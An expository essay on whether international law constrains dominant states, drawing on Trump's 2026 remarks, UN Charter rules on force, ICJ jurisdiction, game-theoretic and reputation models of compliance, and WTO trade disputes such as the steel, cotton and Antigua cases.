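# Whether International Law Constrains Dominant Powers

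## What it would mean for international law to constrain a dominant state

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. It covers matters ranging from the delivery of foreign mail to the decision to go to war. Inside a country, police and courts can compel almost anyone to obey the law, but there is no comparable force above states. A weak state that breaks the rules may face sanctions or even invasion by stronger ones. A dominant state is one so strong that few others, alone or together, can seriously harm it, so it has much less to fear. Lawyers and political scientists have long disagreed about whether international law affects what such a state does at all.

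On 7 January 2026, days after American forces had seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the reporter Katie Rogers asked President Donald Trump in the Oval Office whether anything could stop him on the world stage if he wanted to act. Trump named one thing, according to the transcript in The New York Times (2026): "My own morality. My own mind." When her colleague Zolan Kanno-Youngs asked about international law, Trump replied, "I don't need international law," and added that he was not looking to hurt people. Kanno-Youngs then asked whether the administration needed to abide by international law. Trump said that it did, "but it depends what your definition of international law is".

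These answers are better evidence of what one leader believes, or wants others to believe, than of what his government will do. A president can scorn the law in an interview and still stop short of a breach because an adviser, an ally or a judge objects, and many governments have praised the law while breaking it. The last answer is the most interesting because Trump accepts in it that the law binds the United States but reserves the right to decide what it requires. In its own account of the conversation, which The Irish Times ran in Dublin as *‘I don’t need international law’*, the newspaper also inferred that Trump would be the arbiter of when the law applied to the United States. Hours earlier, he and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had pulled the country out of dozens of international organisations. In September AFP, in *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*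 (2026), described a speech at the UN in which he envisioned a United States free of international rules and refused to join any global regulation of AI.

### Where the rules come from

Whether international law constrains a dominant state may depend on how international law is defined. The usual starting point for a definition is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. It requires the judges to apply treaties, international custom and general principles of law, with earlier judgments and the writings of leading scholars as aids to finding the rules.

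A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, defines customary international law in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* as "unwritten law deriving from practice accepted as law". The Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) sets out two requirements for such law: a general practice among states, and acceptance of that practice as law, which lawyers call opinio juris. Governments routinely congratulate each other on national holidays, but this practice has not become law because nobody thinks the law requires it. Governments also refrain from arresting each other's ambassadors, and because they think the law requires this, it would be law even if no treaty on diplomats existed.

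The difference between treaties and custom matters for a powerful state that wants freedom to act. It can decline to sign a treaty and can often withdraw from one it has signed. Custom binds states generally, without a signature, but somebody has to infer its content from what governments do and the reasons they give. Governments with large legal departments can argue about that for years.

### The rules on force

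There is less room to argue about the source of the rule that the Caracas raid brought into question. The rule comes from the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation. Article 2(4) forbids every member "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence.

The Charter allows two exceptions to its ban on the use of force. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The other exception is authorization by the Council, which has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Under Article 39 the Council determines whether a threat to the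 peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then order sanctions under Article 41 and, if it considers these inadequate, military action under Article 42. Article 53 requires a regional alliance to get the Council's authorization before it takes enforcement action.

Trump had offered a legal theory earlier in the interview. David Sanger asked whether the largest superpower had the right to go in and extinguish any threat. Trump said that "any country would have the right to do that" if it faced a threat, and "much less so" without one. His theory resembles the Charter but differs on the decisive point of when a state may act alone. Under the Charter, a threat to the peace is a ground for the Security Council to act, but the text of Article 51 requires an armed attack before a state may act by itself. Lawyers dispute how close an attack must be before a state may strike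 to prevent it, but Trump's stated reasons for going into Venezuela began with drugs and migrants, and neither fits easily within any of the usual readings of "attack".

### Who applies them

A court could settle an argument of that kind if it had the power to hear the case, but the International Court of Justice has that power only when the states involved have consented. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) describes three ways to consent. A state can accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, which covers legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. It can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. Or it can agree with its opponent to submit a particular dispute after it has arisen, as the United States and Canada did in 1981 over a maritime boundary.

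All 193 UN members are parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, but only 74 accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, according to a 2025 UN budget document. The United Kingdom is one of them, and its legal adviser, Langrish, cited its acceptance as proof of its support for the Court in *United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court of Justice*. The Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists neither Russia nor the United States among the states that accept. The United States accepted compulsory jurisdiction in 1946 and withdrew in 1985, and most cases involving it have reached the Court through clauses in particular treaties.

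Consent, once given, binds a state to some extent. If a state denies that it consented to a case, the Court decides whether it did. If a state stays away from the hearing, the Court can proceed without it, provided the judges satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is sound. Article 94 of the Charter then obliges the loser to comply. If the loser refuses, the winner can turn to the Security Council, which may take measures "if it deems necessary". But a permanent member that loses a case can veto those measures, because a Council decision on such a matter needs the concurring votes of all five permanent members.

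The founders of the UN did plan for something more like a police force. In Article 43, the members agreed to make troops and facilities available to the Council under special agreements, and to negotiate these as soon as possible. They have never concluded one. When the Council authorizes force, it therefore relies on states that volunteer troops, and the state best able to do so is usually the dominant one, so the Council cannot easily use force against that state.

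National courts can also apply a treaty or a customary rule and order officials to follow it, where the country's own law allows this. Police and civil servants ordinarily carry out a national court's orders, whereas the judges in The Hague have no such officials to enforce theirs. However, a national court is an organ of the state whose conduct is in dispute, and that state's legislature may be able to change the law the court applies.

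Most disputes never come before any of these bodies, so governments interpret the rules for themselves and act on their interpretations. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998), a review of the research, notes that realists, political scientists who explain state conduct by power and interest, regard this as a main defect of the system. Trump's remark about definitions therefore bluntly described a freedom that every government has to some degree. But a dominant state is much harder than other states to penalize for acting on an interpretation that nobody outside its government finds credible.

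### Why obedience is not the same as constraint

States do not appear to break the rules constantly, even though so little backs them. The American legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law", and that they keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Koh, in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, thought that about three decades of later research had largely confirmed this, but complained that scholars had generally avoided asking why. D'Amato, who believed that Henkin's sentence had stood the test of time, raised the same question: "If this is true, why is this true?"

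The sentence is about compliance, which is conduct that matches a legal rule, whatever the reason for it. A rule constrains a state when the state acts differently than it would have without the rule. A state can comply fully with a rule that does not constrain it at all, as some simple arithmetic shows.

A dominant state can comply with international law almost all the time without being constrained by it. Suppose its officials take 10,000 decisions in a year to which some international rule applies. In 9,990 of them, the state has no wish to break the rule. It delivers foreign mail, leaves embassies alone and lets airliners cross its territory. In the other ten, the government wants something the law forbids, and it breaks the law every time. Its compliance rate is 99.9 per cent, but the law has changed nothing in the ten cases where the two conflicted. If the state instead gave way in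 four of the ten, the rate would rise to 99.94 per cent. No study would notice the difference, even though the law would have changed the outcome in four of the ten cases that matter.

The example is a little unfair to Henkin, since some of those 9,990 easy decisions may be easy because the rules exist. Without agreed rules for routing aircraft and exchanging mail, countries would have to bargain over every flight and every sack of letters, and even a very strong state gains from avoiding that. But because these rules benefit every state, compliance with them is little evidence of what a dominant state does when it would gain more by breaking a rule.

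Compliance is also hard to measure. Simmons points out that nobody knows what the denominator should be, because a state could break its obligations in countless ways, and scholars who look at the same conduct have disagreed sharply about whether law governs most of it. Court rulings are easier to count, since each one requires a particular state to do a particular thing. But they are a skewed sample, because the governments that agree to go to court tend to be those already prepared to give ground. Treaties have a similar selection problem, as states join the ones they already meant to follow. Even Hans Morgenthau, one of the best-known realists, granted that states had mostly observed international law over four centuries. He attributed this to shared interests and the balance of power, an explanation that no compliance rate, however high, could disprove.

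A breach can also be misleading evidence of whether law constrains a state. Suppose a treaty requires a state to cut a pollutant by 40 per cent, and the state, which would otherwise have cut nothing, cuts it by 25 per cent. The state has broken the treaty, but the treaty has changed its behaviour a good deal. A tally of violations would record this case as a failure of law. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer 2017) makes this point.

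### Three tests of constraint

We therefore need a way to identify what the rule changed. Three tests are mostly sufficient, and a state may pass one but fail another.

In the plainest case, international law constrains a dominant state when the state gives up something it wants because the law forbids it. Suppose the state's navy is following a foreign merchant ship that is carrying missile parts to an enemy, and could board it within the hour. The ministry's lawyer advises that the ship is on the high seas under another country's flag and that no treaty or Security Council resolution gives a right to search it, so the minister lets it sail. If the minister had held back for fear of a nearby submarine, the ship would still have sailed, but the law would not have been the reason. An observer therefore needs evidence of what the state wanted and why it gave that up, and governments seldom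 publish both.

Trump's wish to own Greenland, a territory of Denmark, is on record. When Sanger reminded him in an interview that a 1951 agreement already allows the United States to reopen its old bases there, Trump answered that he wanted ownership, which he said brings "things and elements that you can't get from just signing a document". If the United States nevertheless leaves the island to Denmark, the UN Charter's ban on force will be only one possible explanation. Another is concern for NATO, since Trump acknowledged in the same interview that he might have to choose between Greenland and the alliance.

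International law can constrain a dominant state by changing how or when it acts, even when it doesn't prevent the action. For example, a government decides to bomb a militia across its border, and its lawyers want a credible claim of self-defence. The air force therefore strikes only the depots from which the militia has fired rockets. It removes a bridge and a power station from its target list and waits nine days while diplomats seek a vote in the Security Council, which fails. The bombing goes ahead and may well be illegal, but the bridge and the people who would have been on it are spared. Someone who asks only whether the state broke the law could easily miss this influence. It is also easy to fake, because a state can send the Council a letter invoking Article 51 without changing its plans. If the generals wanted the same targets and date all along, the law did not affect the operation.

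One test of whether international law constrains a dominant state is whether the state suffers harm for breaking it. Suppose that a dominant state puts a 30 per cent tariff on imported steel, in violation of a trade agreement. Its partners respond with duties on its soybeans, and it spends $4 billion compensating the farmers. Not all of that harm results from the illegality, since angry partners might have retaliated against a legal tariff too. The test counts only the harm that does, such as the harm from duties imposed by a cautious partner that would not have retaliated without a tribunal ruling in its favour.

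A cost alone also does not constrain a state. If the state pays the farmers and keeps the tariff, it has done what it would have done without the agreement, but at a higher price. Ministers who remember the $4 billion may hesitate before the next breach, though they may hesitate less if the state is very rich and the sum looks small to them.

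## The sceptics' case that strong states follow the law only when it suits them

Realists expect international law to do little to restrain a dominant state on any matter it cares about. *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law*, published by E-International Relations, quotes Morgenthau's conclusion that international law cannot exist without shared interests or a balance of power (a spread of strength that lets states check one another). Other states cannot balance a dominant state, almost by definition, so on this view the law restrains it only while it shares their interests.

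John Mearsheimer, the best-known realist now writing, starts from anarchy, the realists' term for the absence of any government above states. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), he follows competition among great powers over 226 years and says it is endemic to the modern system of states. He has long argued that international institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and do little by themselves to change what states do.

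Realism of this kind explains broken rules better than the everyday obedience that Henkin described. The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner tried to explain the obedience as well in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They assumed that each state rationally pursues its interests as its leaders see them, but they excluded one possible interest, a preference for obeying the law. They then asked how much obedience four simple games could explain. A game here is a situation in which what each side gets depends on what both sides do, and payoffs are the numbers that rank the results.

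### Four explanations of apparent obedience

Sometimes states follow a rule because none of them wants to do what it forbids. Goldsmith and Posner call this coincidence of interest. Suppose two countries are at war and neither navy captures the other's small fishing boats. A week of patrolling is worth 3 to either country if its ships hunt arms convoys and 1 if they capture fishing boats, and a country loses 1 if its own boats are captured. Each country does better by 2 if its navy hunts convoys, whatever the enemy does. After fifty years, a lawyer could call this uniform practice customary law. But if the boats began to lay mines, both navies would start capturing them.

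In a coordination game, the states do care what the others do, because they all gain from doing the same thing. Suppose a dominant state measures aircraft altitude in feet and its neighbour prefers metres. The first number in each cell is the dominant state's payoff and the second is the neighbour's.

| | Neighbour uses feet | Neighbour uses metres |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant state uses feet | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |
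| Dominant state uses metres | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

The two states prefer different units, but both would rather share either one than have a mismatch. If the dominant state owns most of the aircraft, it can probably keep using feet and wait for the neighbour to give in. Once the neighbour has adopted feet, switching back alone would cut its payoff from 3 to 0, so it obeys the rule without any sense of duty. A treaty is still useful because pilots then know which unit to expect, and Goldsmith and Posner accept that treaties help in this way.

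Cooperation is harder to explain, because each side would gain by cheating. Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, a review of the book, gives the example of the Boundary Waters Treaty, which limits how far the United States and Canada may divert water that flows across their border. Each would like to take more water while the other holds back. With invented numbers, this is a prisoner's dilemma:

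| | Neighbour keeps the treaty | Neighbour breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps the treaty | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| State breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two states faced this choice only once, each would break the treaty, since breaking it brings 5 instead of 3 if the other state complies, and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. But they face the choice every year. Suppose the neighbour responds to any breach by diverting water permanently, and the state values a payoff next year at half the same payoff now. Keeping the treaty is then worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which adds up to 6. Breaking it brings 5 at once and then 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which also adds up to 6. A government that values the future more than this will keep the treaty out of self-interest.

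The same sum shows why sceptics expect less of a dominant state. Suppose it has other rivers, so that it still gets 2.5 a year, instead of 1, after cooperation collapses. Breaking the treaty is now worth 7.5 and keeping it is still worth 6. In general, the state keeps its word only if it values next year's payoff, as a fraction of this year's, at no less than

(T − R) / (T − P),

where T is the payoff from cheating a partner who complies, R the payoff when both comply and P the payoff when neither does. The threshold was 2/4, or 50 per cent, and has risen to 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. If the dominant state gets 3 a year with or without the treaty, no amount of patience will make it comply. The text of the treaty is identical in all these cases, and only the neighbour's power to hurt has changed.

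The last of the four games is coercion. Suppose a dominant state orders foreign trawlers to stay fifty miles from its coast. A small neighbour would lose 2 by staying away and 10 if the coast guard seized its boats, so it stays away, and an observer might mistake this for respect for a maritime boundary. Goldsmith and Posner's earlier article *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999) compares coercion to predatory pricing, in which a monopolist sells at a loss to ruin one competitor and frighten off others. The dominant state might lose 6 by seizing the trawlers to protect fishing grounds worth 4. It would be worse off if it had only one neighbour to deal with, but could come out ahead if the seizure also deterred a dozen others.

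The article tested the theory on the law of neutrality, diplomatic immunity, maritime jurisdiction and prize (the capture of ships and cargo in wartime). It found that most supposed rules of custom reflected only a coincidence of states' interests, and that coercion or repeated dilemmas between two states best explained the rest.

Coercion can explain why weak states follow rules that a dominant state likes, but not why the dominant state, which nobody can coerce, would restrain itself. If the theory is right, such a state obeys a rule only when it does not want to break it, when it gains from a common standard, or when it has a bargain with a partner whose cooperation it values.

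### Why many states are harder than two

All of this concerns pairs of states, but the most ambitious treaties have dozens of members or more. Goldsmith and Posner doubted that such treaties could solve problems in which every member is tempted to cheat. Suppose fifty states agree to limit their catch of tuna, and one of them overfishes. It gains 10, and each of the others loses 1. Any of the forty-nine could impose trade sanctions, but it would lose 3 by doing so and win back at most 1, so each waits for another to act. It could overfish in return, but this would also harm the forty-eight states that had done nothing wrong.

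The members could agree to punish any state that fails to punish a cheat. But they would then have to punish states that failed to carry out that duty, and so on without end. Goldsmith and Posner observed that in practice the victim of a breach nearly always has to enforce the treaty alone. They took this as strong evidence that what looks like cooperation among many states is a set of two-state bargains plus some coordination. The problem is worse when the cheat is a dominant power, because it may retaliate. A state that would lose 3 by sanctioning an ordinary member might then lose 30.

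### What Goldsmith and Posner said in 2021

Sixteen years after the book, Posner and Goldsmith (2021) stood by its theory in *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* and argued that events had borne out its scepticism. They cited Russia's annexation of Crimea, China's disregard of a tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea and the first Trump administration's disabling of the World Trade Organization (WTO) appeals body. They also wrote that the United States had interpreted the right of self-defence so broadly that the exception now cancelled out the ban on force. They claimed only to have supplied tools for understanding these events, not to have predicted them.

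They also thought that the popularity of non-binding agreements, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, supported their view. If legal obligation itself made states more likely to comply, governments that wanted a deal to last would have good reason to make it binding, yet they often choose not to.

Most of their corrections concerned how readers had interpreted the book. They denied saying that international law was a fiction or did not matter, and said that they were not realists in the usual sense. They wrote that a treaty's terms matter a good deal to whether states manage to cooperate, and that a huge amount of mostly bilateral law still works normally. They also said they had not claimed that leaders have no wish to obey the law. They had called that an empirical question and set it aside, partly to see how far a theory could go without assuming such a wish and partly because "states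 comply because they like complying" cannot explain why they sometimes don't. They conceded that many of the criticisms were reasonable and that the methods of the published studies they had relied on could be challenged.

A model that leaves out respect for law can show that much of states' conduct would look the same without it, but not that states lack it. The list of recent breaches also has a weakness, since an invasion that a government calls off on legal advice rarely makes the news.

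### The same assumptions, a different conclusion

Guzman, also a law professor, accepted the book's premise that states are rational and selfish but argued that its conclusions do not follow. The book denied that customary law is "an exogenous influence on states' behavior", meaning that it thought calling a practice law adds nothing to the payoffs that already drive it. But it also accepted that states care about their reputations. Guzman replied that if breaking a customary rule makes others even slightly less willing to trust a state, the rule has changed the payoffs.

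Suppose a dominant state would gain 100 by seizing a foreign port and expects to lose 98 in money and soldiers. If the illegality of the seizure adds 3 to its expected losses, the state leaves the port alone. If its other losses would be only 60, it seizes the port anyway. Customary law would have no influence at all only if no decision were ever as close as the first. Guzman found that hard to believe, though he acknowledged that nobody had strong evidence either way on the effects of customary law.

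Guzman also found a problem in the book's account of treaties. Goldsmith and Posner had said that states treat them as more serious promises than non-binding agreements. Guzman asked why, since governments could signal seriousness more easily by, for instance, printing their most serious promises on red paper and lesser ones on yellow or green. He argued that they most likely use treaties because of the customary rule that treaties must be kept, which would mean that at least one customary rule affects what states do.

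The book had claimed that trade rules meant to solve dilemmas among many states had failed, which Guzman called simply false. In the Kennedy Round, a set of tariff negotiations in the 1960s, governments started from a 50 per cent cut by every participant and then bargained over exceptions. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a concession to one member generally goes to all of them, so countries routinely gave some partners more than they got back. The later collapse of the WTO's appeals system does not settle the argument, because cooperation among many states had lasted for decades, longer than the theory would suggest, but suffered badly once the strongest member turned against part of it.

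The sceptics also have to explain why powerful governments talk about law so much. Goldsmith and Posner answered that governments lose almost nothing by such talk, while silence would mark a state as uncooperative. Guzman objected that the talk often takes considerable effort. The United States worked hard, and in vain, to win the Security Council's support for its 2003 invasion of Iraq, which would be strange if legal approval were worth nothing. It then invaded without that support, so it evidently valued the approval less than the war.

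Guzman's argument refutes the claim that custom never matters. It does much less to show that the law often restrains a dominant state, because the 3 in the port example depends on how much the state needs other governments to trust it. A state that needs their trust very little will face few decisions close enough for the law to change the outcome.

### Whose interest counts as the state's

A more radical objection is that a state has no single interest for the games to start from. Hockett (2006), in *The Limits of Their World*, mocked the book's "black-boxy Scrooge-states" and argued that rational choice models are informative only if the theorist specifies what the players want and how they came to want it. Otherwise the theorist can infer that anything a state did must have been in its interest.

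In a hypothetical cabinet of nine ministers, four want to seize an island, four are opposed, and the ninth would support the seizure only if it were legal. The attorney general advises that it would violate the UN Charter, so the ninth minister votes against it and the motion fails by five votes to four. A scholar who sees only the result may well record that the state had no interest in the island and classify the case as coincidence of interest, even though the law decided the vote.

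The legal scholar David Golove made a similar complaint about the book's history. In remarks that Guzman quotes, he said that Goldsmith and Posner had inferred motives from events and made little effort to consult the abundant evidence of what the decision-makers were thinking. He re-examined the disputes between Britain and the United States over neutral shipping, particularly during the American Civil War, and found that customary law had played "a surprisingly robust role". If he is right, the book's own case study counts against its argument. But Britain and the Union could do each other serious harm, so the episode is weaker evidence about a state that no rival can threaten.

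Goldsmith and Posner had a fair defence for treating states as single actors. Economists treat companies the same way, even though people within a company disagree, and international law mostly places duties on states. They admitted that equating a state's interest with its leaders' preferences was "far from perfect". The simplification does the least harm when the threat comes from outside, because something like a blockade hurts a country regardless of its internal disagreements.

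It does more harm when the state is dominant. Guzman's reply requires foreigners who can withhold something that state wants, and the ninth minister does not need such foreigners. In Koh's account of how countries absorb international rules, law works through a state's own judges, soldiers and civil servants, so it could restrain even a state that no other country can hurt. But those officials can also write opinions that permit whatever the leader wants, and in many countries the leader can dismiss the ones who refuse. Goldsmith and Posner's single calculating actor describes a government better the more completely one person controls it.

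## Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation without a central enforcer

In *How International Law Works* (2008), Guzman answered the sceptics by arguing that breaking the law can harm a state even when no police force punishes it. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, explains that this harm comes from reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Posner and Sykes, who also treat states as rational, think that without a world government the law has to be self-enforcing, meaning that governments must expect others to retaliate for a breach.

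Suppose two countries have a treaty that lets their airlines use each other's airports, and one of them shuts out foreign planes to protect its own airline. If the other country shuts out the offender's planes in return, that is reciprocity, because it has only stopped performing its own side of the treaty. If it also taxes the offender's wine, that is retaliation. A third country that was about to build a railway with the offender reads about the dispute and asks for a deposit first. The offender has lost some of its reputation, even though the third country wasn't trying to punish it.

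Reciprocity doesn't work for every rule. A government is unlikely to respond to torture in a neighbouring country by threatening to torture its own prisoners, and nobody can deny clean air to a country that pollutes the atmosphere. Retaliation works for more rules, but it also hurts the country that retaliates, since a country that taxes foreign wine has to pay more for it. Guzman therefore relied mostly on reputation, which other governments can apply without hurting themselves, by changing whom they trust.

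### When a promise is worth keeping

Suppose a breach brings a state a one-off gain, G, and other states respond in ways that cost it L in every later year. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight its government gives to a loss next year compared with the same loss today. The future losses are then worth δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which adds up to δL / (1 − δ). A government that cares only about these gains and losses keeps its promise if

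G ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × L.

If G is 10 and δ is 0.9, the fraction equals 9. If other states can impose a yearly loss of 3, the future loss is 27, which is more than G, and the government keeps its promise. If they can impose only 1, the future loss is 9, which is less than G, and the government breaks it. This is the calculation for the boundary-water treaty in another form, with T − R as G and R − P as L, except that L can now include losses imposed by all other states, including the neighbour across the river.

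Dominance lowers L, the yearly loss from breaking a treaty. Suppose that an ordinary state that breaks the airport treaty loses 1 a year in routes, 1 in wine sales and 1 through worse terms from suspicious partners. A dominant state loses only 0.4 in routes, because its airlines earn most of their money at home. It loses 0.1 in wine sales, because its neighbour is nervous about taxing its wine and imposes only a token duty. It loses 0.5 through worse terms, because other countries still want to sell in its market. Its total loss is 1 instead of 3, which is low enough to make the breach worthwhile.

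The sum treats the state as a single patient person. Brewster (2009) objects in *The limits of reputation on compliance* that governments decide whether to comply, and that they seldom expect to hold power for as long as the state lasts. Even if L is 3, a government that expects to leave office in two years counts losses of only 2.7 + 2.43, or 5.13, and breaks the promise. The losses would exceed the gain of 10 only if it expected at least five years in office. A secure dictator may be more patient than an elected leader, but a dictator who fears a coup may be less so.

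Retaliation also requires a state willing to carry it out. In Thompson's model, a state punishes a violation if the violation would harm it more than the punishment would. The harm from punishing can be political as well as economic, because other governments may mistake law enforcement for bullying. Suppose a violation harms a state by 12, and punishing it would harm the state by 7 through lost trade and by 3 through criticism from other governments. The state would punish the violation. But if the violator is powerful enough to hit back for another 4, the total rises to 14 and the state does nothing. A ruling from a respected tribunal could then remove the criticism, lowering the total to 11 and making punishment worthwhile again. Thompson thought that rich and powerful states were the most likely to enforce rules, since they often gain the most from them. Their willingness helps less when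 the violator is the most powerful state.

### What a good name is worth to a dominant state

In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) treats a state's reputation as other states' estimate of how much it will give up to keep its word. Suppose they think one state will give up as much as 20 to comply with a rule and another as much as 8. If complying means giving up 5, they expect both states to comply and learn nothing when they do. If it means giving up 15, the first state would damage its reputation by breaking the rule, while the second would improve its own by complying. If it means giving up 50, everyone expects both to break the rule, so neither loses reputation by doing so. Guzman noted that Iceland and Lesotho would likewise earn no credit by promising not to invade each other, since everyone already expects them not to.

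Reputation therefore constrains states least when the stakes are highest, as in many questions of war. It also has less effect on a state whose reputation is already poor. If a government has said for years that it doesn't feel bound by some rule, its next breach will surprise nobody, though it may have got worse terms in earlier negotiations because of that stance.

How much a breach harms a state also depends on whether governments draw conclusions from it about how the state will behave in other fields of law. The political scientist George Downs and the lawyer Michael Jones argued that a state has several reputations, so it might have a good one in trade and a bad one in environmental matters. Goldsmith and Posner took this as a reason to doubt that reputation has much effect. Guzman replied that separate reputations would make reputation matter more in some fields and less in others.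 If only trade disputes affected a country's reputation in trade, each dispute would affect it more. He later compared the effect of a breach to ripples on a lake, strongest at the point of impact and weaker further away.

Brewster doubted that breaking one agreement always damages a country's reputation for keeping others. If voters elect a Green party, for example, their country may become less likely to keep a trade agreement that limits environmental rules and more likely to keep an environmental treaty. Other governments would be foolish to treat a breach of the trade agreement as evidence of general lawlessness. They may also blame a breach on the leader who committed it. If foreigners blamed only the Bush administration for the treatment of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, Brewster argued, the next president could repair the damage to the country's reputation fairly easily. If they instead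 blamed a constitution that gives presidents wide freedom in wartime, later presidents could neither repair the damage quickly nor make it much worse.

Guzman's model implies that a state values its reputation more if it has more agreements still to make. Dominant states make a great many, so a breach can hurt them more than it hurts other states, even though they can pay or threaten partners who don't trust them. Suppose an ordinary state will negotiate 20 agreements in the next few years, and a breach worsens its terms by 0.05 in each, for a total loss of 1. A dominant state can resist demands for better terms and loses only 0.01 in each, but it has 200 agreements to negotiate and so loses 2.

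Which effect is larger probably varies by field. Even a very strong state can't easily keep an air base in an unwilling country without occupying it, but it can set a tariff by itself. Guzman's example of a reputation worth protecting was that of the United States in trade. He supposed that the United States cared a good deal about this reputation because it hoped for a new WTO agreement and a free trade area covering the Americas. WTO members concluded a new agreement on customs procedures in 2013, but the free trade area never came about, and Guzman's supposition now looks dated.

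Distrust can also harm a state in ways other than worsening its treaty terms. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* proposes that governments may see a violation as a sign of a threat to their security. If so, when a state seizes an island, countries with no interest in that island may start buying missiles. This could matter to a dominant state, although by definition such a state can tolerate more hostility than others.

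### Exclusion as a form of enforcement

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that an international police force may be the wrong thing to look for, because law can also be enforced by "outcasting", or denying lawbreakers the benefits of cooperation. Medieval Iceland had no police and left private people to enforce judgments, while the medieval church excommunicated offenders. International organisations mostly leave the exclusion to their member states. In a summary for the law blog Opinio Juris, also titled *Outcasting* (2011), they insisted that outcasting was much more than shaming.

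The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows how outcasting can work where simple reciprocity can't. No country would respond to a neighbour's breach by destroying more ozone, and the members can't deny a violator the ozone layer's protection. The drafters therefore gave them a trade benefit to withhold. The Protocol lets members trade in certain chemicals only with one another, and if they suspend a violator's trading rights, none of them may trade in those chemicals with it.

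Outcasting works only when there is cooperation to withdraw. Hathaway and Shapiro gave the example of Burma in 2011, which was already so isolated that other countries had little left to take away. Too much outcasting can also destroy the cooperation it is supposed to protect, which may be why most outcasting systems require a ruling first. A critic replied in *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting* (Opinio Juris, 2011) that the force of outcasting comes from states' dependence on one another, not from exclusion itself. If the critic is right, exclusion will worry a dominant state only in fields where it depends on others.

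Hathaway and Shapiro conceded that outcasting favours the powerful. Countries that share a market will hardly notice if they exclude a member that buys 1 per cent of their exports. But excluding one that buys 40 per cent may hurt them more than it hurts that member, so they may prefer to overlook its breach. The temptation to do so is stronger in climate treaties because, as Brewster pointed out, excluding a heavy polluter from future agreements would harm the climate more than the original breach did.

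### Who could retaliate in trade disputes

World trade law is the best place to test these ideas because it puts a monetary value on many breaches. A country that thinks another has broken the rules can ask the WTO to have a panel of experts hear the case. If it wins and the loser doesn't comply within a reasonable time, arbitrators decide how much trade the winner may block each year. The WTO collects no fines, and normally only the country that brought the case may retaliate.

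In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The WTO allows such "safeguards" under certain conditions when imports surge. It also lets injured exporters withdraw trade concessions of equal value, though they must often wait three years if the safeguard is lawful. In November 2003 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, ruled that the steel tariffs were unlawful. The European Union had prepared duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including Florida oranges, which it chose partly for their importance in states that Bush needed to win the next year. He lifted the tariffs on 4 December, days before the duties were to take effect.

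The ruling mattered here because the EU had tied most of its retaliation to it. Bush was also under pressure from American companies that bought steel, which had complained about the tariffs from the start, and he said the tariffs had already achieved their purpose. They had protected American steelmakers for about twenty months, and the United States did not have to compensate anybody for that period.

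Such delays weaken the law in general. Suppose again that G is 10 and δ is 0.9, and let L be 1.3. The future loss is 11.7, so the state keeps its promise. If litigation postpones the punishment by three years, the loss is worth only 0.9³ as much, or about 8.5, and the state breaks the promise. The state may also keep profiting from the breach during the litigation.

Brazil's complaint about American cotton subsidies took much longer. Brazil began the case in 2002 and won, but the United States made only some of the required changes. In 2009 arbitrators let Brazil retaliate according to a formula, which came to about $829 million for 2010. Brazil could do part of this by suspending American patents and copyrights. This was a useful threat because breaking a drug patent makes medicine cheaper at home, while a tariff makes imports more expensive. In April 2010, just before Brazil was due to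 act, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. It stopped paying in 2013 and ended the dispute with a final payment of $300 million in 2014.

For several years, American taxpayers subsidised cotton farmers in both the United States and Brazil. In 2014 Congress took cotton out of the main subsidy programmes and offered growers subsidised insurance instead, but in 2018 it made cotton eligible again under the name of "seed cotton". Brazil got a good deal of money and some reform, but the law did not make the United States give up its subsidies.

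Antigua did worse, even though it won its case against American restrictions on internet gambling. It asked for the right to retaliate by about $3.4 billion a year. In 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, which Antigua could take by suspending American intellectual property rights. Hathaway and Shapiro found that it had not used this right by 2011 and thought this understandable, since the United States supplied 58.2 per cent of Antigua's imports, bought 23.5 per cent of its exports and provided for its security. In 2013 Antigua announced plans for a website that would sell American films and music without paying royalties, but years later it was still only threatening to launch it.

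A strong complainant doesn't always do better than a weak one. In 2000 the EU won a case against an American law that lets many bars and restaurants play music without paying its composers. Arbitrators put the harm at about $1.1 million a year. The United States paid for three years and left the law in place. In *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU again asks for the case to be resolved, after the United States had filed another status report. The EU could hurt the United States badly, but the law allows it to retaliate only in proportion to the breach.

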